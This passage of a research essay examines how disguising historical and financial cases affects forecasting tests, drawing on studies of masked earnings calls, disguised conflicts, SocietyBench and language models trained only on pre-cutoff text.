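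The disguise has worked on at least some people. In the blog post *carter racing* (2009), a participant recalls that the room went silent when the class learned which famous incident the exercise was based on. The participant had wanted to withdraw from the race but was overruled by the group's "General Manager". Max Bazerman, who uses the exercise with executives, writes in *The Power of Noticing* that he tells them it isn't really about racing or engines. Saying so is harmless in a class on decisions, but in a test it could prompt people to look for the real case. Neither account gives a recognition rate, so we can't tell from them how often the disguise fails.

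The disguised case changes the domain but keeps some of the original numbers. The shuttle had also flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight, and seals of the kind that failed had shown heat damage on seven of those flights, the coldest of them at 53 degrees. Few students know these figures, but an engineer who has studied the accident might recognize them, and they probably appear many times in a language model's training data.

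Reusing a disguise also makes it less effective. The forum post puts "Carter Racing" and "Challenger" on the same public web page, so a model trained on that page could learn the connection directly. The 2021 version changes the names, which may help prevent a simple match, but it keeps the plot and the numbers.

### Green's disguised conflicts

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, used disguised real conflicts to measure how well people predict. In Green (2002), *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, participants read about six conflicts and chose the most likely decision from a list. Some students used their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, used whatever method they liked. Other students role-played the dispute, and each group's decision counted as its forecast.

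Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one in which the two sides never met, which left eight. The results of the two studies overlap, because they share five conflicts:

| Method | Correct, six conflicts, 2002 (%) | Correct, eight conflicts, 2005 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 27 | 28 |
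| Students using their own judgement | 28 | 31 |
| Game theorists | 37 | 31 |
| Students in role-play | 64 | 62 |

The game theorists' lead over the students in 2002 came almost entirely from the conflict that Green later dropped. On the other five conflicts, 28 per cent of the game theorists' forecasts were right, compared with 27 per cent of the students'. Role-play did better than either group on all eight conflicts in the later study, and its most common forecast was right for seven of them.

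The case closest to a test of strategic judgement was a 1975 dispute in which Syria held back the water of the Euphrates to fill a new reservoir and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Both countries had moved troops to the border when Saudi Arabia called them to talks. With the names changed, 51 per cent of students working alone chose the right outcome, compared with 75 per cent of game theorists and 90 per cent of role-play groups. A random choice would be right a third of the time.

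Green chose conflicts that participants were unlikely to know and disguised names and other details. One of the first six cases, a nurses' pay dispute, kept its real names until a participant refused to play a real person. In the later study, Green asked people whether they recognised the conflict so that he could exclude anyone who identified it correctly. Nobody in the new sessions did. In the earlier study, a game theorist recognised a protest by Dutch artists, and Green dropped that forecast. A student in a role-play recognised an investment decision by British Steel, but she couldn't remember the result and didn't tell her group, so Green kept the group's answer.

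The scores are better evidence than these reports. If many students had known the endings, those working alone would have done much better than chance, but they did only slightly better. In one of the more famous cases, the pay dispute that led to the American football strike of 1982, only 13 per cent of them got it right, against 25 per cent for random choice.

Role-play creates an extra path for leakage, because one person who knows the ending can steer a whole group. The British Steel groups had ten members each, so if one student in a hundred knew the ending, about one group in ten would include such a student. Even if every one of them steered the group to the right answer, that would add only about seven points to a score of 31, which is too little to explain the success of role-play.

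Green's disguises probably held mainly because the conflicts were obscure. A famous case would be harder to disguise, especially if forecasters reason by analogy. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (posted online in 2021), experts did better than chance when they used analogies with other conflicts in a structured way, but no better than chance when they relied on their own judgement. An expert who used that method on a disguised file about Cuba might well list the Cuban missile crisis as the closest analogy, and so base the forecast on the real outcome without noticing. A learner whose AI teacher explained the concept through historical examples might do the same.

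### Masked company reports

Models are trained on far more history than any of Green's students had read, so they are more likely to recognize an obscure case. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested masking on earnings calls, in which executives present the latest results to investors. They had a program replace names, places, dates and numbers in the chief executive's opening statement with placeholders such as "location x", then asked GPT-4o to name the company, the year and the quarter.

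One masked statement mentioned delayed shipments, a retail division, design centres and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly identified it as coming from Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, in the first quarter of 2018. Across all the calls from before the model's training cutoff of October 2023, it named 66 per cent of large companies, 41 per cent of medium-sized companies and 31 per cent of small companies. For Apple, it also gave the right quarter and year 93 per cent of the time.

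Lopez-Lira and colleagues then tried reducing news headlines to their abstract structure. GPT-4o read a headline and described its likely effect on the company in one sentence, leaving out the specifics, and a smaller model masked the result. The news that Amazon had launched its Kindle e-reader in Mexico became a statement that the firm might gain revenue by "tapping into a new consumer base" in "location x". These are the shares of texts for which GPT-4o named the right company:

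| Company | Masked earnings calls, before cutoff (%) | Abstracted headlines, before cutoff (%) | Abstracted headlines, after cutoff (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100.0 | 46.3 | 39.2 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 21.6 | 27.0 |
| Meta | 100.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Nvidia | 93.5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Google | 91.9 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Tesla | 85.7 | 27.5 | 27.4 |
| Amazon | 85.3 | 19.2 | 22.7 |

Abstraction made the companies much harder to identify. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that it still fails, since GPT-4o could name several of them quite often. The last column makes this less certain, because GPT-4o could not have read about the events behind those headlines, yet it named the companies about as often as it did for earlier ones. It may have been guessing from the type of business, or naming Apple whenever it was unsure, which would produce a high score for Apple and low scores for companies it rarely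 guesses.

Two of their other results have a similar weakness. Given single masked headlines about the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5 per cent of the time, five times the rate of random guessing. But always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0 per cent of the time. The model also placed 62 per cent of abstracted headlines about consumer businesses in the right one of five industries, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Its accuracy across all five industries was only 25 per cent, though, so it seems to have answered "consumer" too often.

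The earnings calls are still the strongest evidence and the texts most like a case file. A single headline contains few clues, but a chief executive's statement contains dozens, and each one rules out more companies. When GPT-4o was given a month's masked headlines together instead of one at a time, it named the seven companies in the table 70 per cent of the time. A five-page file on the missile crisis would give the model far more clues to combine than one sentence would.

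When a model writes the abstraction, hindsight can also affect the wording. GPT-4o was given the real headline, including the company's name, when it described the likely effect. For headlines from before its cutoff, its training data could have included what happened next, and that could have influenced the description. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that deciding what counts as a risk, or as important, depends on what a reader knows about later events. If a model writes the abstract version of the Cuban file, its training on accounts of October 1962 may affect which details it keeps, and masking the finished text can't undo that.

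A model can also recognise a company without knowing its future. GPT-4o, for example, could recognise Apple in a 2024 headline without knowing what its shares did that day. But a model that recognises a famous historical case usually knows how it turned out. Re-identification by language models has also become easier in general, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* and Wen and Li (2026) found in *AGENTDOXX*.

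### SocietyBench

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, applied masking to stories closer to politics and strategy. They built timelines of news and public opinion for five real events: a conflict between the United States and Iran, President Trump's tariffs, the American ruling on the sale or ban of TikTok, the threat to remove the computer maker Super Micro from Nasdaq, and a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan. For each event they chose 25 dates, gave models the timeline up to each date, and asked how likely various later developments were. The Chinese and English editions each have 25,364 of these questions.

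Before any forecaster sees a timeline, a program replaces the names and shifts all the dates by one random number of days, up to 180 in either direction. Three other models, acting as auditors, then try to identify the event and its period. If an auditor names the event, the timeline is rejected. If an auditor recognises only the type of event, the program changes more names or picks a new shift, and the auditors try again, for up to five rounds. A final pass repairs sentences damaged by the replacements. The published procedure allows a timeline through after the fifth round even if an auditor still recognises the type of event.

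The six models' forecasts received a calibration score, which measures how close the stated probabilities p came to the outcomes y (1 or 0, as in a Brier score):

score = 100 · (1 − weighted average of |p − y|)

Questions about the near future count for more in the score. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 50, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 75.3. When Wang and colleagues restored the real names and dates, scores rose by only 1.0 point on average, which means the models' probabilities moved about one percentage point closer to the truth. Wang and colleagues infer that the models were not relying on memory of the events.

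That would follow if the models had used only the timeline, so that knowing the real names made no difference. But the result would look the same if the models had already worked out the real names, because revealing them would add nothing. Names can also make forecasts worse. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin in which forecasts from masked headlines beat forecasts from the originals, apparently because general knowledge about the company distracted the model. A net gain of one point could therefore combine a larger gain from memory with a loss from distraction.

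If all five events had happened after the models' training cutoffs, the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. Wang and colleagues give neither the events' dates nor the cutoffs, but they describe the events as finished, and some are clearly too old to meet that condition. The as-of dates for the tariff story span 2,930 days, about eight years, so it must have begun by 2018, long before the developers trained any of these models. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 and Super Micro filed its overdue accounts the following month, both probably before most of the cutoffs. The other two stories may be recent enough that some models' training data covers only part of them.

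The six models' average calibration score was highest on the tariffs, at 72.9, and lowest on the conflict with Iran, at 60.4. Memory of the older story could explain this difference, but so could the length of the timelines, since the tariff timeline has 168 entries and the Iran timeline has 41.

Li and colleagues found that models' Brier scores were less than half as large on questions whose answers they could have seen in training. If showing the real names had helped the models recall that much here, the gain should have been far more than one point. So either the models had little useful memory of these answers, or they were already using it when the names were disguised. The first explanation is plausible for many of the questions, which ask whether something will happen within a period as short as a week, a detail that a model may not remember. It is less plausible for the major turning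 points that a strategy test would ask about.

Wang and colleagues ran a second check on a separate set of questions, which asked for the dates of later events. The models' answers fitted the shifted calendar rather than the real one, so the models weren't simply reproducing memorized dates. They could still have relied on memory, because the program shifts every date in a story by the same amount. A model that has memorized the gap between a hearing and a ruling can add it to the shifted date of the hearing, just as a reader can add six days to the date of Kennedy's speech.

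Wang and colleagues could separate the explanations by masking events from after the cutoffs in the same way and making the same comparison. If a model's scores on masked events fell sharply at its own cutoff, as its unmasked scores did in Li and colleagues' work, the disguise would be failing to hide the events. Wang and colleagues could also ask the six forecasting models, as well as the auditors, to identify each event.

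### What an identification test can miss

Lopez-Lira and colleagues define what a mask has to achieve. A valid mask leaves the model's answer unaffected by anything it learned about later events:

answer(masked file, trained on everything) = answer(masked file, trained only up to the as-of date)

Nobody can check this equation for an ordinary commercial model, because the second version of the model doesn't exist. Testers therefore ask the model to identify the case. If it succeeds, they have good reason to distrust the mask. If it fails, they have learned only that this question, in this wording, didn't bring out a name. (Lopez-Lira and colleagues also require the model to do better than a baseline on masked cases, since otherwise a poor score may only mean that the mask removed too much.)

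What a model recalls depends on the prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for Apple's share price at the end of each month before its cutoff. Given only the date, the model got the direction of the price change right 73 per cent of the time, rising to 84 per cent when it also had the prices from the two previous months. A test that gave only dates would have underestimated its memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore advise against keeping only the cases a model fails to identify and treating them as clean.

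A reader can also be influenced by a resemblance that is too weak to name. Suppose a model reads the abstract version of the Cuban file and would give withdrawal an even chance if nothing came to mind. Something in the file makes it treat the case as the missile crisis with a weight of one third. Its forecast then becomes

⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0.5 ≈ 0.67

and its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.11. Asked to identify the case, the same model might answer that it could be any of several disputes, and an auditor with that answer would pass the file. Even a weight of one tenth would improve the score to about 0.20. The learner could be affected in the same way if the file vaguely reminded her of something that ended well, and she could honestly report that she didn't recognise it.

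Recognizing the type of event may be enough to reveal how a disguised case ended. A reader who can tell only that two nuclear powers are facing each other still knows that they stopped short of nuclear war, which nobody could know on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. An audit like the one for SocietyBench could rate this disguised case as acceptable after five rounds because no auditor had named the crisis.

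Testers can make the audit more sensitive by showing the model a list of 20 real disputes, including the source of the masked file, and asking how likely each is to be the source. If the disguise works, the right one should get a probability of about 5 per cent on average over many files. An average of 15 per cent would reveal a leak even if the model never named a case when asked openly. The listed disputes should be similar in fame and type, since a model might otherwise favour Cuba because it is the best known. The audit should use the same model that makes the forecasts or helps the learner, because a less knowledgeable one may miss cases that this model recognises.

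Testers can also give the learner a version of this audit by showing her the list when they ask whether she recognised the case. Showing it before she has recorded her forecast would encourage her to search for the real case. Testers would need to combine answers from many learners, because one person could easily pick the right dispute out of 20 by luck.

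## What a score on disguised cases measures

Suppose a learner reads a disguised file on the Cuban missile crisis, isn't reminded of any real event, and forecasts whether "Country B" will withdraw. Knowledge of the outcome hasn't affected her forecast. But her file is vaguer than the papers Kennedy's advisers had, and whoever disguised it may have removed facts she needed to apply the concept.

A drop in scores after masking may therefore mean either that masking blocked leaked knowledge, as intended, or that it removed legitimate evidence. Both can happen at once if the model could have read about the cases in training.

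### Masked earnings calls

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, separated the two effects by using only text from after a model's training cutoff. They had GPT-4o-mini, whose cutoff is October 2023, read 2,488 earnings call transcripts from November 2023 to December 2024 and estimate how likely S&P was to lower each company's credit rating within twelve months. The model couldn't remember the outcomes, so if it did worse on masked transcripts, masking had removed real evidence.

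In their example, a company announces that it will lay off 10,000 employees. The news suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful management at a profitable technology company. Once a program has replaced the name and the number with placeholders, the two announcements are identical.

Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of masking. In the simpler one, a small program replaced every name, number and date it recognised with a numbered placeholder, which affected about 19 per cent of the average transcript. In the other, a language model masked the text and a second model tried to identify the company and the date. If the second model succeeded, the first rewrote the sentences, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67 per cent of the transcripts with placeholders, but in 9 per cent of those masked the second way.

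The table shows how well the model's scores predicted real downgrades. Each figure is the increase in the chance of a downgrade when the model's score rises by one standard deviation, so a higher figure means a more informative score. In the last four rows, the researchers used placeholders for everything except one category:

| Version of the transcript | Increase in the chance of a downgrade (percentage points) |
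|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| Placeholders | 4.7 |
| Masked and rewritten by a language model | 4.9 |
| Placeholders, but numbers and dates kept | 5.8 |
| Placeholders, but people and organisations kept | 5.8 |
| Placeholders, but places kept | 4.9 |
| Placeholders, but other names kept | 5.1 |

Keeping the numbers recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost to placeholders, and so did keeping the named actors. These recoveries must overlap, because they add up to more than the whole loss. Numbers and actors are also the most common of the four categories, so keeping them leaves more of the text intact. The ranking is plausible, but the gaps are small, and the scores for the original and the two fully masked versions each have a standard error of about one point.

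The researchers also tested directly for memory by adding transcripts from the year before the cutoff. If the model had remembered downgrades, its scores should have predicted them better in that year, but they did not. Shortening the forecast to three months, which put most of the outcomes before the cutoff, gave the same result. So memory seems to have contributed little even where it could have. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models told to ignore later events kept a much smaller advantage in business than in politics.

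### The same passage, read differently

To find out how masking made the model's results worse, Wu and colleagues had it assess each transcript on ten factors that S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position. For each factor, the model gave a risk score and quoted the passage that best supported it. Masking reduced the number of supported assessments by only about 4 per cent, but the model often chose different passages. On competitive position, masking with placeholders left the quoted passage unchanged for only 34 per cent of the original assessments, and the more thorough masking for 30 per cent.

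Even when the model quoted the same passage, it often judged that passage differently, usually more pessimistically. Its average risk scores for cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity were three to four percentage points higher with placeholders.

Wu and colleagues then divided the loss of predictive power between these two changes. They calculated the losses by changing the passages first and the judgements second, then in the reverse order, and averaged the results. About 41 per cent of the loss came from evidence that had disappeared or been replaced, and about 59 per cent from different readings of the same passage. The split was nearly the same for both kinds of masking. It is a rough estimate because it relies on the model to quote the passages that influenced it, and Li and colleagues' work on clean explanations gives reason to doubt that the model does so.

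Both kinds of loss could occur in the Cuban file. If the masked version leaves out the shooting down of the U-2, the learner loses evidence. Masking can also change how the learner reads the evidence that remains, which is harder to notice. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Do Not Trust Your Gut*, the Soviet government repeatedly denied during 1962 that it wanted to militarise Cuba, and its foreign minister privately assured Kennedy that Khrushchev would do nothing to complicate American politics before the November elections. Someone who knows this will be wary of the next Soviet promise. A learner who knows the sender only as "Country B", with no history, may take the same promise at face value.

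### When a masked score is conservative

Wu and colleagues describe the effect of masking with a simple formula. They put the original and masked scores on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write

masked score = ρ × original score + residual

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores, and the residual is the part of the masked reading that is unrelated to the original one. If the original score already contains everything useful in the masked score, the residual is only noise, and

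predictive power of masked score = ρ × predictive power of original score

The masked score loses predictive power in proportion to how loosely it follows the original. In the credit study, ρ was about 0.9. A one-standard-deviation rise in the original score was associated with a 6.1-point increase in the chance of a downgrade, so the formula gives 0.9 × 6.1 ≈ 5.5 points for the masked score. The masked score should explain about 81 per cent (ρ²) as much of the variation as the original. The measured figures of 4.7 and 4.9 are lower than 5.5, but they also take account of each company's industry and finances, which the formula leaves out.

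If masking only blurs the evidence, a concept that predicts well on masked cases should predict at least as well on full files that are equally free of leakage. A good masked score would then understate what the person could do with all the facts. Testers worried about hindsight should prefer this error, because an unmasked score on famous cases is likely to be too high by an unknown amount.

The defence assumes that the masked reading contains nothing useful that the original lacks. That held for credit downgrades, where the masked score added nothing detectable once the researchers took the original into account. But the masked score did add some information about the share-price reaction to the calls, and about later capital spending, sales growth and value-added growth, so masking may occasionally help a reader notice something. The original score was still the stronger predictor in these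 four tasks, so it was fair to call the masked score conservative.

A more serious problem is that masking can exaggerate how much a concept improves predictions, which is usually what testers want to know. Suppose a dispute ended in withdrawal, and the full file mentions ships turning back. People without the concept give withdrawal a probability of 0.80 and people with it say 0.82, so their Brier scores are 0.040 and 0.032. When masking removes the detail about the ships, people without the concept say 0.50 and people with it say 0.65, for scores of 0.250 and 0.123. Everyone does worse, as the formula predicts, but the concept's benefit grows from 0.008 to 0.127. The masked test correctly shows that the concept helps people who have little else to go on, but not that it would have helped an adviser who knew the ships had turned back.

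Testers can measure the damage before anyone looks up an outcome. Wu and colleagues define an "anonymization gap" for each document:

gap = |masked score / ρ − original score|

If the original score is 1.0, the masked score is 0.5 and ρ is 0.9, the gap is |0.56 − 1.0| = 0.44. Masked scores predicted downgrades least well where this gap was large. When it was one standard deviation above average, they lost about 37 per cent of their predictive power with placeholders and 24 per cent with the more thorough masking.

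For an obscure border quarrel, testers could have one group of readers forecast from the full file and another from the masked file, then rewrite the masks that change the average forecast most. They can't do this for Cuba, because nobody can forecast from the full file without hindsight.

### From credit ratings to crises

The design of the credit study would work for strategy, as long as testers use disputes that ended after the model's cutoff. The study's general lesson, that numbers and actors affect how people and models interpret everything around them, also applies. A blockade by 20 ships differs from a blockade by two, and a threat means more from a government that has carried out its last three threats.

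The size of the loss on one kind of case can't be assumed for another, and it varied a great deal even within finance. Placeholders reduced the model's predictive power by about 23 per cent on downgrades but only about 6 per cent on the share-price reaction. Replacing the names and numbers in news headlines also caused little loss, although they made up 38 per cent of the text. Credit ratings depend heavily on debts and cash flows, while a file on a diplomatic crisis has fewer figures and more statements of intent, so testers have no standard correction to apply.

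The effect of disguising a case also depends on the forecaster. Masking the company names kept GPT-4o-mini from using the large amount of information it had about those companies. A learner who has never heard of either country in a 1920s border quarrel loses little when the names are removed, though she loses as much as anyone when the troop numbers are removed. If she works without an AI assistant, testers can safely leave most of the figures in. If she uses one, they have to weigh the value of each detail as evidence against the risk that it helps the model identify the case, and the details that carry the most evidence can also carry that risk.

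Weak masking can make forecasts worse without disguising most cases. The placeholders left two-thirds of the companies identifiable, yet they reduced predictive power about as much as the thorough method did. The result also suggests that a model that can identify a company when asked doesn't necessarily use that ability when it forecasts. This is less reassuring for a famous crisis, because a model that can identify the case can usually recall its outcome too.

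### Reminders of other wars

A disguise that hides the real case may still remind readers of a different one. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science undergraduates an invented international crisis and asked how to resolve it. Some students read a version with incidental similarities to the Second World War, and others read one with incidental similarities to Vietnam. The similarities had no bearing on the decision, but they changed the students' advice.

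Expertise may not protect people from this. In the same work, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. All three groups were small, so the studies are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports a much larger set of related experiments, in which 4,444 Americans were given foreign policy scenarios where a president sometimes justified a decision with a historical analogy. On average, the analogy increased belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, about as much as other reasoned justifications did. The experiments confirm that comparisons with the past can persuade. They didn't test Gilovich's finding that irrelevant details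 can too, because the analogies were open arguments that people could weigh.

*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) cites earlier research in which surface resemblance largely determined which past case people thought of. Once they had a case in mind, they were fairly good at comparing its causes and roles with those of the new one. A learner could therefore reason carefully about the disguised crisis and still go wrong because a detail such as an island or a blockade reminded her of an unhelpful precedent.

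People can assign the roles differently even when they have the same precedent in mind. In January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, Spellman and Holyoak asked students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to match the other participants with people and countries from the 1930s and 1940s. Of the 42 students with usable answers, 21 matched President Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with the United States of World War II. Another 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight mixed the two schemes.

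The taught concept is also ambiguous. "A leader backs down when given a way to claim success at home" could apply to either side in October 1962, since Kennedy faced elections in November. A learner who applied it to the United States, disguised as "Country A," might predict that the blockade would end first. Her forecast about the missiles would then be weak evidence of whether she understood the concept, so testers should ask which leader she had in mind.

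Researchers can also check for irrelevant reminders by writing two disguises of the same case, with the same strategic facts but different invented names and settings, and giving each to a different group of learners. If the average forecast is 0.7 with one disguise and 0.5 with the other, the invented details are influencing the learners.

### Who does the conceptual work

The most abstract disguise of the missile crisis described the pledge as a gain that the leader could present at home, so most of the learner's work was already done. An author who has never heard of the concept may make the opposite mistake and leave out everything about the leader's public. The learner then has nothing to apply the concept to and has to guess, and the score may measure what the learner already believed about rival powers. *Challenges to Creative Thinking* used this kind of gap deliberately, presenting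 military officers with a crisis and limited information to study the background theories they brought to it.

A low score can mean that the concept is bad, that the learner hasn't understood it, or that the masked file lacks information the concept needs. Testers can tell these apart by having someone who doesn't know the outcomes predict them from both the full and the masked files, applying the written definition step by step. If the predictions fail even on full files, the concept is probably at fault. If they succeed on full files but fail on masked ones, the masking has removed too much. If they succeed on both and the learner still does badly, the learner probably hasn't understood the concept.

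High scores are just as hard to interpret. If most of the disputes ended in withdrawal, a learner can score well by always predicting it, and a lesson full of leaders who backed down could teach her to do this. Surface cues can also raise scores. Governments may tend to make offers when a crisis is already easing, so a learner who predicts withdrawal whenever she sees the word "offer" could do well without thinking about the public at home.

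### Cases in pairs

To rule out these shortcuts, testers can use pairs of cases that differ only in the feature that the concept names. The idea has a long history in science. Gentner and Markman (1997) describe how the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who thought that a power from the Sun moved the planets, compared this power to light and contrasted it with smells and the heat of a furnace. These also spread outwards, but he thought they lost substance on the way. Gentner and Markman call such contrasts "near-misses". Press and Golubev's nearby negatives served the same purpose in chess.

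Here is a pair based on the missile crisis. Both files contain these facts: Country B has put missiles on an island near Country A, whose navy is blocking further shipments. Country B's leader privately expects an invasion of the island. Country A has just promised in public not to invade if the missiles leave. The files differ in one sentence:

- **Version 1:** For months, Country B's newspapers have warned that Country A is about to invade the island.
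- **Version 2:** For months, Country B's newspapers have assured readers that Country A would never dare to invade the island.

In Version 1 the leader can announce that he has saved the island. In Version 2 he would be giving up the missiles in return for something his people think they already have. The promise and the military position are the same in both. A learner who has understood the concept should give withdrawal a clearly higher probability in Version 1, say 0.70 against 0.45. A learner who just believes that offers end crises will give it about the same probability in both.

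The more obvious contrast, between a public promise and a secret one, would be worse because a public promise is also harder to break, and people who had never encountered the concept might prefer it for that reason. Each learner should read only one version, because anyone who sees both can tell which sentence is supposed to matter.

The pair also gives some protection against a failed disguise. If readers recognise Cuba, their memory of the ending should raise both forecasts, perhaps to 0.90 and 0.65, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the error. The protection weakens as the forecasts approach 1, because they have less room to differ.

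An invented pair tests only understanding, because Version 2 never happened and has no outcome. To find out whether the concept is real, testers need pairs of actual disputes with similar forces, stakes and length, where only one leader had a way to claim success. A pair is informative when exactly one of its disputes ended in withdrawal. If the concept is worthless, the leader who could claim success will be the one who withdrew in about half of these pairs. Knowing the general rate of withdrawal doesn't help someone pick which leader withdrew, because that rate is the same for both disputes.

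The number of pairs that ended alike also matters. If 30 of 40 pairs did, the feature seldom decides the outcome, even if it correctly predicts the difference in the other ten. Real cases also never match perfectly. A government that offers its rival a graceful exit may already want a settlement for other reasons, which would make withdrawal more likely whether or not the exit mattered.

### Predicting the steps as well as the ending

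A concept that explains why something happens also implies what should happen along the way. If Khrushchev withdrew the missiles because the US pledge not to invade Cuba gave him a success to announce, his announcement should mention the pledge. Testers can ask about this step separately and check the answer in newspapers of the time. They need steps that would be unlikely if the concept were wrong. Leaders claim success after almost anything, so a claim of success is too easy to predict, and testers should ask what Khrushchev would cite as the success.

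Asking about steps can also separate two learners who give the same final forecast. One thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the leader can present the pledge as a success. She expects him to withdraw with probability 0.9 if he can and 0.3 if he can't, which makes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Suppose two forecasters each give a 0.78 probability that a leader will back down. The first bases this on the concept being tested, which is whether the leader can claim success. The second thinks most leaders back down eventually, and gives the same figure whether or not the leader can claim success. Their Brier scores for this case will be identical, even though only the first is using the concept.

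### Where the concept and common sense disagree

If the concept and common sense lead to the same prediction in 16 of 20 cases, only the other four can show whether the concept adds anything. When two rules disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so each such case tests one rule directly against the other. Schut and colleagues used the same principle when they looked for new chess concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

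Common sense might suggest, for example, that a small country facing an overwhelming fleet will give in, while the concept suggests that the country will refuse if the stronger side offers nothing but public humiliation. To find cases where the two predictions differ, testers could collect forecasts from people who haven't had the lesson and keep the files on which the average forecast and the concept's prediction fall on opposite sides of a probability of 0.5.

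Researchers have to choose the case files before anyone checks the outcomes. If they picked only disputes whose outcomes surprised people, common sense would be wrong in every case, and any rule that contradicted it would get a perfect score.

### Where the concept should make no difference

The concept doesn't apply to some disputes. Two governments may confront each other in secret, for example, or neither may have offered anything. A learner who understands the concept should recognise that it doesn't help with these cases, so her forecasts for them should be about the same as before the lesson. If her average probability of withdrawal on them rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the lesson has made her expect withdrawal in general. That expectation alone would improve her score on a set of disputes where most leaders did back down.

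## Using models and cases that do not contain the outcome

Masking a case doesn't remove the outcome from the model's weights or the learner's memory. Testers can avoid the problem by using a model whose training text ended before the event, or a case whose outcome neither the learner nor the model has come across. They can also ask about events that haven't happened yet.

### Models trained only on earlier text

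The ideal assistant for a border dispute of the 1920s would be a language model trained on no text written after the dispute. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which comes close. It was trained on about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98 per cent of the text comes from digitised books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of London criminal trials.

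Scans of old books contain newer text, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. Luo and colleagues removed this text with simple rules. Teaching the model to answer questions was harder, because developers normally use answers written by living people or modern models, which would bring in knowledge the cutoff is meant to exclude. Luo and colleagues therefore accepted an answer only if its words came from a single pre-1913 passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". However, a modern model wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked for anachronisms.

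To find out whether the cutoff held, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They first measured how surprising each event was to the model:

surprise = −log₂ P(description and year of the event) / length of that text in bytes

TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. It began rising around the cutoff, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat across the decades.

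They then asked several historical models to explain and date the events. They used only the 1,744 questions that a modern model had answered correctly, and a modern model also graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The loose standard required only the detail.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict / loose (%) | Later events recalled, strict / loose (%) |
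|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5 / 53.3 | 0.0 / 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, best version by the strict standard | 1913 | 6.2 / 20.3 | 0.1 / 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6 / 13.5 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The leakage rates are very low, but most of these models also fail to recall the earlier events they were supposed to learn. TypewriterLM can date and explain only 6 per cent of those events, so it would probably miss most later events even if they were in its training text. The result for talkie is more convincing because the model recalls more than half of the earlier events by the loose standard and less than 1 per cent of the later ones.

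Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks to their sources. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably reached TypewriterLM through a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. That series began in 1882, and the library catalogue dates a series by its first year, so later volumes passed the filter. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 apparently reached an earlier version of the model through the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Official serials like these record the outcomes of many political disputes, so this gap in the filter is serious for a test of strategy.

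### talkie and Lüshi-1840

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The training text stops there because later American works are still in copyright. The filter missed some later text, and the model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The division of Germany is a large hint about how the European crises of the 1930s ended. At least one version could also name the American president in 1936 and some of the laws he had signed, though the announcement attributes that answer to an earlier, smaller version in one place and to the released model in another.

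Chinese sources pose a different problem, because the open collections of classical texts don't give publication dates. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained little from after 1644 except scattered material from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Liu gave the model trained on this collection the Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, and the character it ranked most likely to come next was the first in the name of the following reign.

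Liu then rebuilt the collection from 12,262 books. In the new model, Lüshi-1840, that character fell from first place to 203rd. But when Liu searched the books for clues that the cleaning rules hadn't used, he found more late material, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in a medical classic and at least four books that may date from after 1840. None of Liu's tests of the finished model revealed this material. A model can therefore pass tests of its cutoff even if it was trained on later text.

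Lüshi-1840 also has too little information about the years just before its cutoff. Its surprisal at historical events, relative to a modern model's, is already rising for events of the 1820s. The court chronicles that make up much of its recent history stop in 1820, and officials did not compile the next reign's chronicles until 1856. An official in 1839 would have had far more information about the 1830s than the model has. Testers who set the as-of date at a model's cutoff therefore need a case file that covers the preceding years as well as the dispute itself.

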